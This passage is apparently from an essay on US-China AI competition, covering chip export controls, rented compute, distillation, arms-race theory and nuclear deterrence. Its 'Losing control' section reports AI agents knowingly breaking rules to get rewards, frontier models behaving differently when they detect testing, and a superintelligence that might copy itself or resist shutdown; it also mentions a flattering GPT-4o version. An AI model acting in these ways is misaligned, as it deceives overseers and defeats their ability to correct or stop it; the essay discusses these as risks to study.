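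Quartz (2026) reported that some Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips despite US export controls, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), responded that companies headquartered in China had needed a licence all along, wherever they operated.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented compute at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

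That forecast came out in October, before Washington acted. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". To count these units, regulators multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

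989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit allows far too few chips to train a frontier model. It also applies to data centres linked into one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt. Indonesia and Brazil helped found WAICO, but Singapore helped found Pax Silica and is still subject to the rule. CoCom's members, by contrast, bought American technology on better terms than the countries they were helping to contain.

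Congress is close to passing further restrictions. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, with three chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make businesses track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would push allies to sell China fewer chipmaking machines. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still cover several important tools that China can now buy.

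According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House had not voted on this text as of 9 December, but Congress was on track to pass it within days. The previous year, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed. The mood changed after Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that prosecutors suspect of diverting chips to China. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang denies sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

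### How far behind China is

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated this for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They estimated how much power each building could use from the size and number of cooling units in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 105,000 working Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips, for a total equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

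The true figure could plausibly range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's figure. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei's total output is also small. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia ships the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that this share would fall to 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled production.

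The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use it, and that about two-thirds of those depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

China has access to more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because Chinese companies have also bought, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. The rented chips alone provide more compute than Huawei will produce this year. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the American advantage in compute at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

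DeepSeek is moving towards Huawei's chips. It reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*), half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. According to the technology site TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. This shows that the chips are good enough to run a model for the public. Training a frontier model is harder, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks.

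Despite this shortage of compute, Wang puts Chinese models only six to nine months behind American ones. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, estimates that the gap has grown from between three and six months to nine.

A large gap in compute can mean a short delay because the frontier moves so fast. Epoch AI's earlier research suggested that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds. Together these multiply the effective compute behind a frontier model by about 4 × 3 = 12 each year. If a Chinese developer has a ninth of its American rival's compute and both improve at this pace, the delay is:

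ln 9 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.88 years

That is ten to eleven months, a little more than the gap Wang reports. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that export controls could hold China to a small fraction of American compute and still delay its models by less than a year. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that this matters more than a lead of a few months, because a country with more compute can put more AI workers into research, the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces.

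### Why models leak

Training a frontier model takes large buildings full of chips, but the finished weights fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who has them can make more copies without a factory. Most sharing between the two countries is legal, however. Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models that Chinese developers can study and adapt, and American companies use Chinese models. In 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said that its customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models.

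Researchers also publish their methods. Google engineers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and DeepSeek explained how it trained R1. Competitors can't learn everything from a paper, but it can save them months of failed experiments.

Researchers also carry knowledge when they move between countries. For now, this mainly benefits America because, as Wang points out, Chinese researchers move to American laboratories for higher salaries and far more compute. Washington has wasted that advantage before. In 1950 it accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, of being a communist and stopped him from leaving. Five years later it let him go to China, where he led its missile programme.

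The most disputed leak is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. They send a strong "teacher" model many questions, collect its answers and adjust a "student" model to make it more likely to produce those answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities without its developers seeing the teacher's weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but American companies forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.

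In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Chinese officials reject the charge as groundless. DeepSeek has said that the web pages it used for training contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not include those answers on purpose.

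Outsiders cannot easily check the accusation or the denial, because the American companies hold the account records and the Chinese companies hold the training data. Even if the accusation is true, distillation does not account for all of the Chinese developers' progress. They have published useful methods of their own, and they still need compute to train the student model and serve it to users. Developers who rely on distillation also have to wait for the next teacher model, much as Soviet factories had to wait for IBM's next machine.

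American companies can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning. According to Parekh, the laboratories and the government acted against distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips all at once in November. These measures don't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Does denial buy time?

Supporters of the controls say they keep China behind during the years that matter most. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Chinese developers' preference for Western chips suggests that access to them matters. Epoch AI's earlier *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that these developers would keep training on Western chips when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips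 was unstable and poorly documented.

Critics reply that denial forces China to build the industry it lacks. A precedent within the Western camp is Britain, whose scientists had helped build the American bomb. Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later. China is now spending heavily. Hart reports a government target of 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030 and planned investment of $532 billion. Chinese buyers also avoid American chips even when Washington would license them. A company that has been cut off once has good reason to accept a worse supplier at home, and its orders pay for that supplier to improve.

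China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, but the controls changed the behaviour of private companies, which had preferred Nvidia and now have to help Huawei succeed. That will probably make China's chip industry stronger in the 2030s than it would otherwise have been, even though China has less compute now. An American official who expects the decisive developments in AI within five years should therefore favour the controls much more than one who expects the rivalry to last decades.

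The effect on hostility is harder to measure. When Congress took up the measures in the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has already shown with its rare earth controls that it can retaliate. But losing access to the best chips is much less dangerous for China than losing its oil was for Japan in 1941, because China can still run its economy and armed forces, and its AI developers can still do good work on older or rented chips.

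Frequent changes of policy may combine the drawbacks of selling chips to China and banning them. If Washington permits sales one year and bans them the next, Chinese companies can stock up on Nvidia chips while the government keeps paying for substitutes. The Blackwell ban in the defence bill would run for at least 18 months, but a new chip factory takes years to build, so Beijing is unlikely to stop building just because the ban might end.

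## Arms racing

A government that fears a rival can try to slow the rival down, as Washington does by withholding chips from China, or it can build more weapons. In 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 nuclear warheads between them. By 1986 they had more than 60,000, far more than either needed to destroy the other. Whether AI could set off a similar build-up depends on what drove the first one, especially how much each side was reacting to the other.

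### The security dilemma

Jervis set out the standard theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), more than twenty years before he tested it on the Cold War. He begins with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag and all eat well if every man stays at his post. If one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter will chase the rabbit if he doubts the others will stay, and if he voices his doubts, they will start to doubt him.

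Unlike the hunters, states make others less safe by many of the things they do for their own safety. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, complained that naval superiority would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct, because Germany did build its fleet to use against Britain, but the British often forgot how threatening their own fleet was.

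If each side answers the other's build-up, both can end up poorer and no safer. But a government that knows its rival is nervous should expect it to arm as a precaution, so new weapons alone don't prove bad intentions, as Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) points out. Fear still grows if the government thinks its rival may already feel safe and so have no defensive reason to arm. American officials who assume Beijing knows they would never attack first are therefore likely to see any Chinese build-up as aggressive. The usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to build up military advantages and show resolve, as Glaser notes in *Fear Factor* (2024). If Beijing is arming out of insecurity instead, that policy may frighten it into arming faster.

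The dilemma is worse for states that could not survive being cheated. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was strong enough to cope if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". People who expect AGI to give its first owner a decisive advantage reason as the supporters did.

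Jervis then asks two questions about the weapons themselves. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a dollar of defence can offset more than a dollar of attacking forces, a country that feels threatened can restore its safety with a smaller build-up than the one that alarmed it. The rival's next response is smaller still, and the race dies down. The second is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos or retaliate against its cities, so a large force of them revealed little about its owner's plans. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were little use against other submarines, so either superpower could add more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

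The answers combine into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states must arm like aggressors and may strike first. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and careful states can live with it. Most of history fits here. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms differ** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may succeed. An example would be missile submarines that were easy to hunt. | Doubly safe: states can protect themselves without alarming others. An example is missile submarines that nobody can find. |

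Europe before 1914 belongs in Jervis's most dangerous world only because its leaders expected a short war that the first to move would win. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's computers. Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer may differ between cyberattack, drones and biological weapons. As in 1914, governments may act on their guesses long before anyone can check them.

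Rosato (2026) thinks Jervis is too optimistic. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, he argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, whatever weapons they have, and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, the United States and China can't escape it by choosing less threatening technology. How intensely they compete could still vary, though, and that matters a great deal. The superpowers were rivals in both 1949 and 1986, but they had far more warheads in 1986.

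### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was there. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the best-known pair:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two rival countries, and dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's arms are growing. The number k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called the number a "fatigue", because weapons cost money and a country that already has many finds it harder to add more. The last term, g, is "grievance", which leads the first country to arm even if its rival has no weapons. The second equation has the same form, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

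The race settles down if a × b is greater than k × l, which means that fatigue outweighs reaction. For two identical countries with a = 1 and g = 10, both sides have the same amount of arms when the race stops, so:

0 = kx − x + 10

x = 10 ÷ (1 − k)

If k, the strength of each country's reaction to the other's arms, is 0.5, each ends up with 20 units of arms. If k is 0.9, each ends up with 100, so a reaction less than twice as strong produces five times as many weapons. If k is 1, each adds 10 units a year forever, and if k is above 1, they build faster and faster.

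Reducing the grievance lowers the level at which a stable race settles, but it can't stop an unstable one. Two countries with k above 1 would keep arming even if they resolved most of their disputes. The two kinds of race are also hard to tell apart early on. Starting with no arms, countries with k = 0.9 would each have about 18 units after two years, and countries with k = 1.1 would each have about 22. After twenty years, the figures would be about 86 and 640.

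*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) shows that when two countries respond to each other after a long enough delay, an arms race that would have settled can begin to swing up and down instead. Slow bureaucracies, intelligence services and supply systems can create this danger even when both governments have good intentions.

Richardson's equations are famous, but the evidence for them is limited. He said that they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew at an accelerating rate, as the equations predict for an unstable arms race. But domestic lobbying by arms makers and generals could have produced the same growth even if neither alliance was reacting to the other. Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence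 of stable Richardson-type reactions in military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The American build-up of the 1950s appears to have been a reaction to Soviet weapons, many of which did not exist. At an air show in July 1955, ten new long-range bombers flew over Moscow, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American analysts soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these bombers. The fear faded after U-2 spy planes began to photograph Soviet airfields in 1956.

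In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to America. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead, but the following year photographs from the first American spy satellites showed that the United States was well ahead.

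| | American forecast | What the Soviet Union had | What the United States had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1960 | As many as 800 | Fewer than 200 | More than 500 B-52s |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1961 | As many as 500 | Four to six launchers | Several dozen, plus about 80 shorter-range missiles on submarines |

Washington reacted strongly, as Richardson's k term predicts, but to an estimate of Soviet strength. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The highest missile estimates came from the Air Force, which would receive most of the new American missiles. Khrushchev also exaggerated his strength to gain respect without paying for more missiles, which helped bring about an American build-up that he could not match.

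Later events fit the equations less well. The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967, but the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 by 1972. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had been too low for much of the previous decade. Harold Brown, another defence secretary, complained in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Richardson's equations can be made to fit this by assuming a large Soviet grievance, perhaps left over from the humiliation in Cuba, but the grievance term is flexible enough to fit almost any build-up. The Soviet build-up probably owed a good deal to the country's own arms industry and its determination never to be so far behind again.

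### Is AI an arms race?

Paul Scharre of CNAS thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow abnormally fast in response to each other, and he saw no such growth in military AI, which at the time took up less than 1 percent of the American defence budget. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a broader category but still little more than 1 percent of the budget. By contrast, Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) estimated that nuclear weapons and everything connected with them took 29 percent of American military spending from 1940 to 1996.

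Most specialists agree with Scharre about AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use terms such as "technology race" rather than "arms race". But scholars accept that this wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

There are already signs of an arms race between the United States and China. In 2014 the Pentagon launched a plan to use autonomous systems and AI to offset Chinese and Russian advances, including Chinese missiles that could threaten American ships and bases. Chinese strategists studied the plan closely and developed their own ideas about "intelligentized warfare". In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, citing China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.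 Each step was a response to what the other side was building, although the spending was small by Cold War standards.

A race to AGI could escalate without showing up in any defence budget, because private companies pay for nearly all of it. For that to happen, two governments need only believe that the winner will dominate and watch each other for signs of progress. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the US and China are in such a race yet. They argue that neither has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. The point about chips soon became outdated, because Washington restricted rented compute in November and Congress then moved to ban sales of the best chips.

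Spending on data centres looks much less like a reaction to China. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American commentators called it a new Sputnik. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, the day after the release, but they had clearly prepared it before anyone knew how good R1 was. Much of the American build-up would probably continue even if China stopped developing AI, because American companies are also competing with one another.

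### What nobody can count

Satellites ended the missile gap because missiles need launchers, and analysts who can count the launchers know roughly what the enemy can do. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Epoch AI could estimate the number of chips at Huawei's site from its cooling units, but no photograph shows what a model trained on those chips can do. Even the model's developers learn this gradually, through tests that often miss capabilities.

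The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public, but even a government that had counted every American chip would have had no warning of the discovery. Washington also cannot be sure that a Chinese laboratory with a similar model would announce such a discovery. Since two companies found weaknesses independently, others may too, and a government that kept a weakness secret could read messages its rival believed were safe.

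The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees this kind of uncertainty as the main danger. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the riskiest time is the long period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten this period, provided governments could see some signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to simulate a crisis and estimate how the other side would interpret a blockade or a threat.

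The missile gap supports part of this argument, because better information made the Americans less afraid. But that information came from satellites, and building missiles faster would not have provided it. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which governments tend to reduce when they think they are in a race. She acknowledges that if one country is open and the other hides its work, the open one may lose. Simulations could also mislead both governments in the same way, and leaders might trust them too much because a machine had produced them.

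### Racing for customers

The first atomic bombs came from government projects with one customer. Officials set the goals and kept the work secret, and nobody on the project had to please investors. Frontier AI comes from companies that need revenue to pay for their next model. They can't hide their best products for long without giving up sales, so rivals learn more about those products than Stalin's scientists could have learned about the American bomb from newspapers. But the companies also face new competition every few weeks, and they can lose customers by delaying a product for safety work, even if no foreign power gains from the delay.

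Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks this pressure is already visible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Some companies used to hold new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test them. Brundage accepts that part of the change came from more practised testing, but companies were still releasing models with problems they could have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

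Commercial success also weakens the fatigue that slows an arms race in Richardson's equations. A country that bought more missiles had less money for everything else, and this eventually slowed the nuclear race. An AI company that builds a better model may earn enough to build a larger one, and its country gets richer as well as stronger. This lowers the fatigue coefficient, *a*, so even a mild reaction to the rival can keep the race going. Smith describes a related argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who thought that military technologies with increasing returns would make Richardson's model obsolete. Fatigue can still slow an AI race, since companies can run out of investors, electricity or paying customers.

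Companies can also gain from alarming the government, as the Air Force did in the 1950s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI, while advising the US government on AI policy in 2025, warned it of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Abiri argues that governments gain no lasting advantage by dropping safety rules to go faster, because rivals catch up too quickly. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That evidence is weaker now that some estimates show the gap growing again. Even so, a nine-month lead is short compared with the time a society would need to recover from a serious accident.

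### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A country might lose the race, or racing might start a war, for example over Taiwan. Both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, which is new, is that people might lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, whichever country built them.

Haste also made the nuclear race dangerous for the countries that took part. The Soviet Union rushed to produce plutonium at Mayak in the Urals, and in 1957 a badly cooled tank of waste exploded there and contaminated thousands of square kilometres. In 1961 the reactor of the K-19, a missile submarine the navy had hurried into service, lost its coolant, and eight sailors died of radiation within weeks. Unlike a bomb or a reactor, an AI system might also copy itself or resist being switched off.

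An advanced AI system might do both. Developers train models partly by rewarding results they like, so a model can learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI agents already knowingly break rules to get a reward. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, because it might need the same resources they do and would have a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

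This is far from certain to happen. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. It is also uncertain whether people could contain such systems. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, doubts that anyone can reason usefully about superintelligence when nobody can define it properly. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

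Racing would make loss of control more likely. Developers would have less time to learn how to control their systems and would move people and compute from safety research to speeding up development. Secrecy would prevent American and Chinese scientists from helping each other. If several developers disagreed about whether a system was safe, the least cautious could release it and expose everyone to the risk.

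Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead in the race could make AI safer, because it would leave the United States time to slow down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead to improve safety.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety work to do, from none (0) to enough to remove the danger (1). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely,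 the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would make winning worth about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e) × s. The leader therefore avoids being overtaken as long as:

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With complete enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces it to 60 percent. With almost no lead, disaster is almost certain. Aschenbrenner's point about a large lead therefore holds in this model, but if export controls doubled the American lead and also doubled the enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the world would be no safer.

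Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams who know more about each other can be in more danger. A team that can't see its rival's progress may keep some safety measures because it might be far ahead, but one that sees a rival close behind has a stronger reason to cut them. This complicates Kreps's case for openness, because governments that can see each other's progress may be less likely to blunder into war but more likely to rush out an unsafe system.

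The model assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to a complete enemy, which few people would accept if the disaster could kill everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the United States and China each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. If leaders think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each government has a selfish reason to pause. If they think it would be much less bad, they race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, like the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt. A clear leader may also pause while the follower sees an opportunity and keeps racing. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence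 until scientists agree it can be safe, but readers can check the mathematics.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, reaches a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point. In its simplest game, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

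The conclusions of both studies therefore depend on how much leaders fear a disaster that would hit both countries. Polls cited by Roussel and colleagues found that 64 percent of Americans want nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Trump, who declared in 2026 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", has given little sign that he shares this fear.

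## Deterrence and the temptation to strike first

Deterrence keeps an arms race from becoming a war by ensuring that an attacker would lose more than it could gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate. The Soviet Union did not reliably have such forces until the second half of the 1960s, about twenty years after Hiroshima. Until then, American leaders could consider attacking while they were still ahead, and some of their advisers thought they should. A paper published by OpenAI suggests that these early years may be the closest parallel to AI's effect on security, because several powerful technologies arrived together and governments had to rethink how to protect themselves.

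### "Why not today?"

A country makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The American case for one in the late 1940s was that the Soviet Union would soon have atomic bombs, and the United States would never be as safe again. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

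The argument for striking first became public in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, urged Americans in a speech to become "aggressors for peace". A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if someone gave him the order. The Truman administration suspended Anderson, disowned the speech and later sent Matthews to Ireland as ambassador.

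In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that the idea of preventive war had reached much further into the US government than most people assumed. In a private note of September 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. Less than a year later, he told reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and around the end of 1954 his administration formally ruled it out.

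Preventive war had always had practical problems. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. A military study in 1949 estimated that a successful attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without making the country surrender, and the Red Army could meanwhile have occupied Western Europe. NSC-68 rejected it partly for this reason and partly because most Americans, who remembered Pearl Harbor, would have found a surprise attack repugnant. By the mid-1950s the United States had far more bombs, but the Soviet Union had enough to destroy London and perhaps New York.

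American leaders therefore never had a period in which a preventive attack was both likely to work and fairly safe. Their moral objections were real, but nobody knows whether those objections would have stopped them if victory had looked easy and certain.

### Forces that could hit back

Both countries remained vulnerable to a first strike even after they had nuclear bombs. In the early 1950s, American bombers were parked close together on a few airfields. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND calculated that a fairly small Soviet attack could destroy most of the bombers stationed overseas before they took off. Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence was much harder to maintain than people thought, because weapons that survived an attack still had to receive orders, reach the enemy and get through its defences.

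The US Air Force began to keep some of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The first submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and from 1962 underground concrete silos held US missiles that needed no fuelling before launch.

The Soviet Union took longer to build a nuclear force that could survive a first strike. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 it had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, which took hours to prepare for launch. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined an attack that would destroy the Soviet long-range forces on the ground. He thought it had a fair chance of success, but he could not rule out that a few surviving weapons would kill millions of Americans, and Kennedy never came close to ordering it. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles in silos and had begun to patrol the American coast with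 modern missile submarines.

McNamara's planners decided that the United States had enough weapons if, after a surprise attack, it could still kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Once both sides could do this much damage, people called the situation mutual assured destruction, or MAD. MAD was never perfectly stable, and planners on both sides kept looking for ways to escape it.

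### A first strike in numbers

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each carrying one warhead, and its enemy fires two warheads at each of them. Each attacking warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. A launcher survives only if both miss:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

About 4 of the 100 launchers therefore survive. The result changes if 20 of them are on submarines that the attacker cannot find.

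| Defender's force | Calculation | Launchers that survive |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 in known places | 100 × 0.04 | 4 |
| 80 in known places, 20 on hidden submarines | 80 × 0.04 + 20 | about 23 |
| The same, but the attacker can find half the submarines | 90 × 0.04 + 10 | about 14 |

The attacker does badly even in the first case. If every shot succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is 0.96 to the 100th power, or less than 2 percent. Finding half of the submarines removes about 40 percent of the retaliation, but the 14 remaining warheads could still destroy a city each.

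Missile defences would make the attacker bolder. If they stopped 80 percent of the retaliating warheads, about 3 of the 14 would get through, compared with 5 of the 23. An attacker could also hope that its defences would cope better with a small, disorganised retaliation than with a full attack. That is why missile defences can look aggressive to the other side, and why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them in 1972.

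### Could AI find the submarines?

Submarines and mobile missiles survive by hiding, which works because the sea is noisy, satellites take more pictures than people can study, and submarines and trucks leave only faint traces. Software that quickly combined all this information might find many of the launchers that are safe today. The Cold War gives some support to this worry. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green showed that American forces had become much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most outsiders believed at the time.

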